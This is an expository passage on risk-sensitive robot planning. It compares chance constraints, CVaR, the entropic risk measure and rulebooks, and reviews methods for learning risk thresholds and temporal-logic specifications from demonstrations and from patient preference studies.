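A learning program can use robustness as a reward because it is a number. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) do this in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, for tasks that combine small STL formulas in a tree with instructions such as "first this, then that". They point out that the policy with the highest expected score need not have the highest satisfaction probability when chance affects the outcome. A policy that usually succeeds by a wide margin and sometimes narrowly fails can score better than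 one that always narrowly succeeds.

Suppose policy A satisfies the formula with a margin of 10 in 90% of runs and violates it by 0.1 in the rest, while policy B always satisfies it with a margin of 1. The average scores are 8.99 and 1, so the learner chooses A, which fails in one run out of ten. Averaging lets large margins in successful runs offset failures in others, even though passing 10 meters from one pedestrian does not reduce the harm of hitting another.

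Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove a weaker guarantee. If $U$ is the score and $U^*$ the highest score that any run can achieve, then

$$\Pr(\text{satisfied})\ge\frac{\mathbb{E}[U]}{U^*},$$

because violations never score above 0 and successes never score above $U^*$. With $U^*=10$, the bound is 0.899 for A, very close to the truth, but only 0.1 for B, which always succeeds. In a deterministic environment, the problem disappears as long as a positive score is possible from every starting state.

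Either of two changes to the objective would reverse the choice between A and B. Capping each run's margin at 1 gives A an average of 0.89 and B an average of 1. Averaging only the worst 5% of runs, a measure called CVaR, gives A a score of −0.1 and B a score of 1. CVaR is a better way to use robustness than a plain average if the aim is to avoid failures.

Robustness also loses its effect after a violation, because nothing that happens later can raise the lowest margin so far. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner therefore add a penalty for every unsafe moment, in proportion to how far the robot is over the limit. The robot incurs a smaller total penalty if it leaves a forbidden area sooner, an incentive that the chance-constrained vehicle described earlier didn't have.

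### What CVaR costs to compute

How hard it is to plan with CVaR depends on how harm or reward arises during a run. Křetínský and Meggendorfer study two cases. In weighted reachability, a run's reward is that of the first target state it reaches. In mean payoff, it is the long-run average reward per step. For a single kind of reward, an algorithm can find a policy that meets limits on the average, the value at risk and the CVaR in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. For weighted reachability, the algorithm solves a linear program for each possible reward, taking that reward as the value at risk. The delivery routes are weighted reachability problems, since the harm depends only on how the trip ends.

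With several kinds of reward, each with its own CVaR limit, the problem is NP-hard, partly because a random mixture of policies can have a lower CVaR than either policy alone. For example, suppose action $a$ always earns 5, while action $b$ earns 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing. Over the worst 20% of runs, both average 5. Choosing between them with a fair coin lowers that average to 3.75, because the worst 20% of the combined runs contain all of $b$'s failures and none of its successes. A planner that only maximizes CVaR therefore never needs to randomize, unlike the chance-constrained planners described earlier.

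The planner may still need to randomize when it also has to reach a certain average. If the average must be at least 6 and the CVaR (the average of the worst 5% of outcomes) must be at least 2, then $a$ fails the first requirement and $b$ fails the second. Choosing $a$ with probability 3/4 and $b$ otherwise meets both, with an average of 6 and a CVaR of 2.5.

Rewards or harms that accumulate make the problem much harder. In *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes*, Piribauer and Baier (2024) consider totals that can go up and down, like the charge of a battery. They prove that any program that could decide whether some policy's CVaR exceeds a given number could also be used to solve the Positivity problem. Solving that problem means deciding whether every term is at least 0 in a sequence where each term is a fixed weighted sum of the preceding ones, as in the Fibonacci numbers,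 and nobody knows whether a program can always do this.

The related Skolem problem, which is to decide whether some term is exactly 0, reduces to the Positivity problem and has been open for almost 90 years. *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026) notes that mathematicians have solved it when each term depends on at most four earlier ones. According to *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026), it was still open in general in November 2026.

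Going back to probability thresholds would not avoid this difficulty, because Piribauer and Baier prove the same hardness result for the probability that such a total exceeds a limit. If the total can only grow, as accumulated damage does, both problems can be solved in exponential time.

CVaR is also harder to estimate from tests. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, cite a bound for continuously distributed harms between $a$ and $b$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true CVaR exceeds the estimate from $n$ runs by no more than

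$$(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{\alpha n}}.$$

For harms between 0 and 1, about 41,000 runs are enough to keep this error below 0.1 with 95% confidence, but the bound requires 41 billion runs for harms up to 1,000.

An engineer who knows what the severe harms are can do much better by counting them directly. After about 600,000 trips without a fall, the engineer can be 95% confident that the probability of a fall per trip is below five in a million. Falls then add at most 0.1 to the CVaR.

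### Why the worst 5% changes during a run

Static CVaR is applied once, at the start, to the total harm of the run. A robot that reapplies it during the run may abandon its own plan, just as someone who planned to squander any lottery winnings may change their mind after winning.

Suppose a robot meets a storm on 5% of trips and otherwise does no harm. In a storm it can shelter, which always causes a harm of 10, or drive on, which causes a harm of 5 with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.1. Before the trip, the worst 5% of runs are the runs with a storm. Their average harm is 10 if the robot shelters and 6.5 if it drives on, so it plans to drive on. Once a storm begins, the worst 5% of the remaining possibilities have a harm of 20 if the robot drives on and 10 if it shelters, so it shelters.

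This reversal violates the independence axiom, as the 5% limit on risk did. To keep to the plan, the robot has to remember that all storm runs belonged to the original worst 5%. When the storm starts, its tail share should therefore rise from 5% to 100%, so it should then minimize average harm.

In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm that updates the tail share in this way and chooses an action for each combination of state and share. It treats CVaR as a game against an opponent who can make bad outcomes more likely. For the worst 5%, the opponent may multiply probabilities by up to 20, just enough to make the storm certain. Researchers built on this algorithm for years, until Hau and colleagues found a small MDP in 2023 for which the algorithm returns the wrong policy.

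Godbout and Durand (2025) explain the error in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes*. In that MDP, half of all runs pass through a certain state, and the planner maximizes the average reward over the worst half of runs. The computed policy takes one action in that state if the tail share is at most 0.5 and a different one if it is higher. The robot arrives with a share of 0.5 and takes the first action, and the runs through that state are then the worst half of all runs. To give those runs their full weight, the opponent would have to raise the share to 1, but the policy would then switch to the other action. The calculation therefore never gives full weight to what the robot actually does, so its result is too optimistic.

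Godbout and Durand also prove that no repair can produce a single policy of this type that is best for every initial tail share. In the same MDP, initial shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a share of 0.5 in that state, but each requires a different action. They advise planners to compute a separate policy for each level of caution. One way is to use the minimization formula for CVaR, where the planner fixes $t$, minimizes the average harm in excess of $t$, and then looks for the best $t$. As with GUBS, the planner must track what the run has accumulated so far, which can make the number of states very large.

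The main exception is the entropic risk measure,

$$\rho_\theta(L)=\frac1\theta\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta L}\big],$$

where a larger θ means more caution. Xia and Pan trace its use in MDPs to Howard and Matheson, who found in 1972 that it has its own Bellman equation. If a robot has already done harm $c$ and will do a further harm $L'$, then $e^{\theta(c+L')}=e^{\theta c}e^{\theta L'}$. The past multiplies every option by the same number, so it can't change which option is best. With $c(s,a)$ as the harm of a step, the equation is

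$$V(s)=\min_a\Big\{c(s,a)+\frac1\theta\ln\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,e^{\theta V(s')}\Big\}.$$

In the storm, sheltering has an entropic risk of 10, while driving on has a risk of 8.0 when θ is 0.1 and 15.4 when θ is 0.5. The robot with θ at 0.1 therefore drives on, and the more cautious robot, with θ at 0.5, shelters. Each makes the same choice before and during the storm. Average harm is also consistent over time, but any caution has to be built into the scale of harm itself.

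The exponential makes the entropic measure very sensitive to large harms. With θ = 1, a 0.03 probability of a fall has a risk of 996, and a one-in-a-million probability still has a risk of 986. With θ = 0.01, the risks are 650 and 2.2. An engineer can therefore choose θ sensibly only after deciding what scale to measure harm on.

### The number that nobody wanted to give

All the calculations for the delivery robot assume that a fall is 1,000 times as bad as a late parcel. Engineers write tasks as logical formulas partly to avoid such numbers. CVaR needs them, so it brings back the disagreement about values that a city council can set aside when it only limits the probability of failure. A precise-looking result can also hide how arbitrary the severity scale was.

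The objection is serious, but it also applies to a single formula. A specification that counts a fall and a late parcel as equal failures in effect sets the ratio to 1, which almost nobody would defend. A rough ratio may also be enough. A CVaR limit of 0.9 rules out the stairs if a fall is more than 1.5 times as bad as a late parcel, so people who put the ratio at 10 and people who put it at 1 million can agree to avoid the stairs.

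On the terrace, the parcel is never late, but the probability of a fall is 0.0002. The terrace's CVaR is lower than the corridor's if a fall is less than 200 times as bad as a late parcel, and higher otherwise. The choice between them therefore depends on how much worse a fall is than a late parcel, which is the number the engineer hoped to avoid.

### A separate limit for each kind of failure

The usual reply is to write several formulas, each with its own limit, so that nobody has to decide how many late parcels equal one fall. This is enough for the three original routes, since the robot already chose the corridor under the earlier limit of 0.001 on falls. It would make the same choice under any limit below 0.03.

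If the terrace is also available and takes 9 minutes, the robot prefers it to the 10-minute corridor, because it is faster and its fall probability is a fifth of the limit. Over 5,000 trips, the terrace saves 83 hours and avoids about 200 late parcels, but causes one fall on average. That may or may not be a good trade, but the robot makes it without weighing the fall, because a fall probability within the limit doesn't count against a route.

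Separate limits also can't be used to rank routes when every route breaks one. Suppose the corridor, the terrace and the detour are closed, leaving the stairs and a crowded lobby where the robot falls with probability 0.002. Both exceed the limit, so both violate the formulas, although a fall is 15 times as likely on the stairs.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, offers a way to choose in such cases without a common scale. Each rule $r$ has its own measure of violation, its own risk measure $\rho_r$ and its own threshold $\gamma_r$. A plan τ has the score

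$$\max\{\rho_r(\tau)-\gamma_r,\,0\},$$

which is the amount by which its risk exceeds the threshold. The designer ranks the rules by priority, and may leave some of them unranked, such as damage to property and harm to animals. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, it scores better on some rule of higher priority.

The rulebook ranks falls above lateness and lateness above travel time. The lobby exceeds the fall limit by 0.001 and the stairs exceed it by 0.029, so the robot takes the lobby. The rulebook still ranks the terrace above the corridor, because both score 0 for falls and the terrace is faster. It also ranks a route that is late on every trip above a punctual one whose fall probability is 0.0011, just over the limit. In both cases it behaves like an ordinary chance constraint.

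Rulebooks are more useful for differences in severity within one kind of failure. Wongpiromsarn suggests measuring collisions by the kinetic energy they transfer. Braking helps a car meet a limit on the CVaR of that energy even when it can no longer avoid a crash, and the engineer can set the limit in joules without comparing joules to minutes. Such limits take more computation than plain probability limits. A planner can handle several probability limits with one linear program if each run ends at its first success or failure, but Křetínský and Meggendorfer's hardness result applies once several kinds of harm each have a CVaR limit.

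## Can an acceptable level of risk be learned from people's behavior?

Every method described so far needs somebody to supply a number, such as a probability threshold or a weight for how much worse a fall is than a late parcel. A robot could try to infer the number by watching people work or by asking them to judge examples. It would have to infer the formula that separates success from failure, the probability with which the person wants that formula to hold, and whether the person uses a probability threshold at all. Existing methods are fairly good at finding formulas. Some also produce a probability, but it often depends more on the examples than on anyone's attitude to risk.

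### Learning a formula from good and bad systems

In *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025) learn an LTL formula and its threshold together. Their program, PriTL, takes as input two sets of Markov chains, one labeled positive and the other negative. Each chain is a complete model of one system or policy, so the program can calculate probabilities exactly instead of estimating them from recorded runs.

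PriTL goes through LTL formulas from the shortest to the longest and skips those that merely restate others. For each formula φ, the model checker PRISM computes the satisfaction probability in every chain. Let $p_\varphi$ be the lowest of these probabilities among the positive chains and $n_\varphi$ the highest among the negative ones. If $p_\varphi$ exceeds $n_\varphi$ by more than a set tolerance (0.05 in the experiments), the program returns

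$$P_{>m}[\varphi],\qquad m=\frac{p_\varphi+n_\varphi}{2}.$$

If no single formula separates the two sets, PriTL tries joining several with "and" or "or".

Roy and colleagues tested PriTL on a slippery 8-by-8 grid with two campsites and several holes. Ten positive policies learned to reach campsite *a* and avoid the holes, while ten negative ones learned only to reach the campsite. PriTL checked 24 formulas in 1.8 seconds and returned $P_{>0.76}[\mathrm{G}\,\neg hole]$. In a harder case, the positive policies had to visit both campsites and the negative ones only one. PriTL took 24 seconds to find $P_{>0.5}[\mathrm{F}\,a]\wedge P_{>0.99}[\mathrm{F}\,b]$.

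The first formula describes the difference between the two sets of policies, so it omits the campsite, which both sets reach. It would be a poor specification of the task, since a parked robot satisfies it.

The threshold also only separates the positive examples from the negative ones. If the worst positive policy avoids the holes with probability 0.96 and the best negative one with probability 0.70, the threshold is 0.83. Adding a negative policy that avoids the holes with probability 0.90 raises the threshold to 0.93, although nobody has become less tolerant of falls. In another experiment, Roy and colleagues labeled policies good if they succeeded with probability at least 0.95 and bad if they succeeded with probability between 0.5 and 0.9. For one task, PriTL returned the correct formula with a threshold of 0.93, which largely recovers the researchers' own dividing line.

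Their last experiment compares two versions of a protocol by which parties A and B exchange secrets bit by bit. For the positive version, PriTL found the formula that B learns A's secrets first with probability above 0.88, and the threshold rose to 0.97 as the number of secrets grew. The formula describes a real difference between the versions, but A would be unlikely to accept it as a requirement.

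Other learning methods use numbers that are even easier to mistake for a risk allowance. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) presents a method for learning ordinary LTL formulas from labeled recordings that faulty sensors may have corrupted. The engineer limits the share of recordings that the formula may misclassify. A 5% limit applies to how often the formula disagrees with the labels, not to how often a robot may fail.

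### A belief over formulas

A few demonstrations usually fit many formulas. If a person puts the plates on a table before the cutlery, that may be a rule or a coincidence. Shah, Li and Shah (2020), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, therefore give the planner a belief, which assigns each candidate formula a probability of being the one the person meant. A run scores 1 for each formula it satisfies and −1 for each it violates, and the planner can combine these scores by any of four criteria:

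- **Most likely** counts only the formula with the highest probability.
- **Maximum coverage** adds up the scores of all the formulas, however unlikely each one is.
- **Minimum regret** adds up the scores after weighting each by the formula's probability.
- **Chance constrained** keeps the most likely formulas until their probabilities add up to at least $1-\delta$, drops the rest, and adds up the weighted scores of those it kept.

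A later paper, *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), gives a small example in which a robot can place a fork, a bowl and a plate. The person doesn't want the fork placed. With probability 0.3, they want the plate placed before the bowl, and with probability 0.7, they want the bowl placed and don't mind about the plate.

| What the robot places | Most likely | Maximum coverage | Minimum regret | Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 |
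|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, then bowl | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Bowl only | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Bowl and fork | −1 | −2 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

Placing the plate and then the bowl satisfies both formulas, so it is the best plan under maximum coverage and minimum regret. The other two criteria drop the less likely formula, so they rate plans with and without the plate equally. But if δ is below 0.3, the chance-constrained planner must keep both formulas, so it also places the plate.

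The 0.7 reflects uncertainty about what the person wants, so it is a different kind of probability from the 0.80 chance that a quick grasp succeeds. A robot that uses the quick grasp on 100 objects will pick up about 80, but if it places only the bowl on 100 evenings for the same person, it will satisfy that person either every time or never. Practice won't reduce the uncertainty about the person's wishes, but a single question might. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2021) uses a similar probability for a drone that learns about an obstacle from demonstrated flights. The probability that the drone's path is safe reflects its uncertainty about the constraint it has learned.

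Shah and colleagues tested the criteria on a task of setting a table with eight objects, including three dishes that had to be placed in a fixed order. After 30 demonstrations, the belief covered 25 formulas, and the true one was the fourth most likely. They then simulated 20,000 runs for each of four planners.

| Criterion | Formulas kept | Different orders used | Runs that broke the true rule |
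|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 1,962 | 3 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 4,253 | 5 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 4,882 | 13 |
| Most likely | 1 | 10,215 | 10,080 |

The planner with δ = 0.3 did well even though it had dropped the true formula, presumably because the formulas it kept also required the right order. The most likely formula lacked one of the ordering rules, and the planner that relied on it violated the true specification in half its runs. Dropping formulas is thus fairly harmless if the remaining ones contain the same important rules, but the planner cannot check whether they do.

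### When the person meant the other 5%

Suppose a robot believes with probability 0.95 that a family wants all the cutlery on the table, and with probability 0.05 that the family also wants the knives kept out of reach of the high chair. A chance-constrained planner with δ = 0.05 drops the formula for the second preference. It may put a knife beside the high chair every evening, even if moving the knife would take no extra effort.

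A reported probability of 0.95 does not show how the failures are distributed. If the beliefs are accurate and 1,000 families have such a robot, about 950 get what they wanted and about 50 have a robot that may break their rule every day. The robot may also fail when it acts on the formula it kept. If it succeeds with probability only 0.95, the overall probability that it does what the family meant may be as low as 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

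Safety rules are especially likely to fall in the dropped 5%, because demonstrations seldom include the situations in which they matter. If no child was at the table during the demonstrations, they contain no evidence for the rule about knives. The minimum regret criterion keeps the unlikely formula, and the robot follows it when doing so doesn't conflict with the likely one. But the criterion weights formulas only by their probability, so a rule that protects a child gets no more weight than an equally unlikely rule about napkins.

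A robot can often do better by asking the teacher than by guessing. In the later paper, the robot performs the run whose probability of being acceptable is closest to 0.5, and the teacher judges it. In the small example, this means placing only the bowl. If the teacher accepts this, the plate was optional. In a study, 27 participants each gave two demonstrations and answered three such queries, and none of the robot's final test runs set the table incorrectly. However, a robot that asks about the most uncertain runs first will be slow to test a rule it considers only 5% likely.

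These answers also concern single runs. A teacher can tell from one run whether the table is set correctly, but not whether the robot would fail 1% or 10% of the time. Learning a probability threshold requires evidence about choices between risks.

### Skill confused with tolerance

Suppose an operator picks up fragile parts by remote control and succeeds in 95 of 100 attempts. She may be content with a 5% failure rate, or she may hate every breakage and be doing the best she can. The record is the same in both cases. (It is also imprecise, since 95 successes in 100 fit a true success rate anywhere from about 0.89 to 0.98.)

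McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, propose a method that learns chance constraints from experts and describe the learned bounds as the experts' risk tolerances. For each dangerous state $x$, the method infers a limit $\psi(x)$ on the probability that a single action leads there. It sets

$$\psi(x)=\max\{r(x),\Psi(x)\},$$

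where $r(x)$ is the highest such probability among the actions the expert took. To find $\Psi(x)$, the method takes the safest action in each state from which $x$ is one step away, and picks the highest of the resulting risks. This ensures that no state leaves the robot without a permitted action.

Suppose an expert walks along a ledge and takes steps with fall risks of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. If every position on the ledge offers at least one step with a fall risk of 0.05 or less, the learned limit is 0.05. But the expert may have taken the 0.05 step reluctantly, because nothing safer was available there. The second term can also raise the limit above the risk of any step the expert took. If the safest step at the narrowest point of another ledge has a fall risk of 0.08, the limit becomes 0.08, although the expert may have avoided that ledge because of this risk.

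McPherson and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid, and it found the forbidden states and actions in five steps. But they had fixed every limit at 0.25 in advance, so the test didn't show that the method can recover a person's risk tolerance. Demonstrations in that grid could hardly have revealed it. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes in one of the seven other directions at random. Away from the edges, a robot therefore has a 0.9 risk of entering a neighboring forbidden cell if it aims at that cell and a risk of about 0.014 if it doesn't, so any limit between those values forbids the same moves.

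To distinguish skill from tolerance, an observer needs to know what else the person could have done. The observer could offer the operator a slower gripper that succeeds 99% of the time. If she takes it, the 5% failure rate came from the old gripper's limits rather than her tolerance for failure. If she refuses, she accepts the extra failures to save that much time, but she doesn't necessarily have a threshold of 0.95.

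### Threshold or trade-off?

Suppose a person sends a robot by a route that succeeds with probability 0.96, although another route, which succeeds with probability 0.93, would be 5 minutes faster. The person may require a minimum probability of success, which could be anything above 0.93 and up to 0.96. The choice is also consistent with having no minimum and weighing time against the probability of failure at a fixed rate, if the person considers a failure worse than losing about 167 minutes (5/0.03).

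We can test whether a person has a threshold by increasing the time saved and seeing whether the choice changes. It also helps to offer a second pair of routes, both above the supposed threshold. The table compares two people. One has a threshold of 0.95 and otherwise wants to save time, and the other considers a failure as bad as losing 600 minutes.

| Slower route | Faster route | Time saved | Threshold of 0.95 | Failure costs 600 minutes |
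|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.93 | 5 minutes | Slower | Slower |
| 0.96 | 0.93 | 30 minutes | Slower | Faster |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 1 minute | Faster | Slower |

A person who switches in the second row doesn't have a fixed threshold between 0.93 and 0.96. Refusing to switch is weaker evidence that a threshold exists, because someone who turns down even an 8-hour saving may have one or may consider a failure worse than losing 16,000 minutes. The third row helps to distinguish these explanations. Someone who gives up 0.03 in probability of success to save one minute must consider a failure less bad than losing 33 minutes, so no fixed judgment of how bad failure is fits both choices. The usual overweighting of near-certainty doesn't explain them either, since it makes the improvement from 0.96 to 0.99 more valuable than the one from 0.93 to 0.96.

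The test assumes that the person knows the probabilities and that a minute matters about as much in a long delay as in a short one. An 8-hour delay can ruin a day in a way that 96 delays of 5 minutes don't, so moderate changes are more informative than extreme ones.

### What patients accept when the benefit grows

Medical researchers have run similar tests for years. *Different diseases, different needs*, a survey about gene therapy, describes one called the probabilistic threshold technique. Respondents choose between a standard treatment and one with a higher benefit and some risk, and the researchers vary the risk until the respondent switches. The result is the maximum acceptable risk for that benefit. Despite the technique's name, this result is not evidence that the respondent has a fixed threshold, which would stay the same if the benefit were larger.

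In most of these surveys, the risk people would accept changes with the benefit offered. According to *Patient Preferences for Post‐Radical Cystectomy Treatment in Muscle‐Invasive Bladder Cancer*, Japanese patients would accept a 40% risk of serious side effects for one more disease-free year and a 72% risk for two. *Quantifying Benefit-Risk Trade-Offs Toward Prophylactic Treatment Among Adult Patients With Hemophilia A* reports that Chinese patients would accept an extra 2.3% risk of developing inhibitors, a complication of treatment, to cut their yearly bleeds from 12 to 6, and an extra 4.6% to cut them to zero. Researchers calculate such figures from a statistical model of many choices, and a model that gives every avoided bleed the same value would produce this doubling automatically.

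*Patient preferences in the benefit–risk assessment of atopic dermatitis treatments in China* allows a more direct comparison because it holds the risk constant. About 1,950 patients considered a treatment with a risk below 0.1% of a severe reaction, such as a malignant tumor. The share who refused it was 67% when it offered partial recovery and 56% when it offered near-complete recovery. The larger benefit changed some answers, but most patients refused in both cases. The highest risk they accept may be below 0.1%, or they may want a benefit greater than near-complete recovery in return for this risk.

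*Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care*, a survey of patients with multiple myeloma, found that one group traded benefits against risks, while another tried to minimize the risk of dying from the treatment. The researchers could calculate a maximum acceptable risk only for the first group. The second group resembles a planner that maximizes the probability of success more than one that accepts any plan whose probability of success is above a threshold.

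For two more years without a relapse and with only minor limits on daily activity, the first group would accept up to an 8% risk of death from the treatment, or up to a 30% risk of hospitalization with severe side effects if the risk of death was zero. Treating these figures as two separate limits would be wrong, because a treatment with both risks at their maximum would satisfy the limits but be unacceptable to the patients. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022), in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, warn about this misreading and calculate which combinations of risks people would accept.

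All these answers concern hypothetical treatments, but they are better evidence about tolerance than a record of past behavior because the researchers know which alternatives each person turned down.

### Robots that model people's attitudes to risk

Robotics researchers have varied the odds more often than the benefit. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people to imagine driving a rental car toward a yellow light. Running a red light would cost them $500, and if they stopped they would be late and fined for it. Most chose to stop both when the light had a 95% chance of turning red and when it had a 5% chance, although driving on had the higher expected reward in the second case. A threshold above 0.95 on the probability of not running a red light would explain these choices, but so would a strong dislike of the ticket. Raising the fine for lateness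 while keeping the chance of a red light at 5% would help distinguish the two explanations.

In the second task, people stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain, while an unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time. In the laboratory, participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The unstable tower averaged 21 points, only one more than the stable tower, so even slight risk aversion explains the choice. A robot that used prospect theory to predict its partner's choices got in the way less, and the pair finished sooner, than one that predicted people would favor the higher average. This shows that modeling risk attitudes is useful, but prospect theory wasn't tested against a threshold. It was tested only against a model that can never predict that most people will choose the lower average, and almost any model that allows for caution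 would have beaten that one.

*Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a pilot study with ten people, varied the probability that a robot would disturb a shared movement. Five always made the effort to compensate, whatever the probability. The other five compensated more often as the probability rose. This gradual rise looks more like weighing risk against effort than applying a fixed threshold, though people who apply a threshold inconsistently can produce the same pattern. The five who always compensated may have had a very low threshold, or may have found the effort trivial.

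A learning program is also limited by the models of risk it can choose from. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, had ten people follow an erratic car in a driving simulator. Using about a minute of data per person, their program inferred attitudes ranging from nearly risk-neutral to highly cautious, and it predicted the driving better than a model that assumed risk neutrality. But the program uses only coherent risk measures. A chance constraint is a limit on value at risk, which isn't coherent, so if a driver used one, the program would describe that driver by some other rule. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, speed up this kind of learning by choosing situations likely to reveal more about the person's risk preferences, but they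 use the same type of model.

Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, assume instead that people maximize the expected utility of their total reward. They prove that two utility functions can fit everything a person does in one environment but imply entirely different behavior in another. Seeing the person's best policies in every possible environment would identify the utility function uniquely. Their utility functions are continuous, so utility cannot jump at an aspiration level, and the proof assumes that the person has no probability threshold.

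They also asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do at each point of a small five-step problem. Ten let the amount they had already earned affect their choices, as a curved utility function predicts. Someone managing a risk allowance over the whole run might do the same, because the remaining allowance also depends on what has happened so far. Nobody can observe a person in every possible environment, but a few choices like those between routes can rule out a particular risk threshold or a constant penalty for failure.
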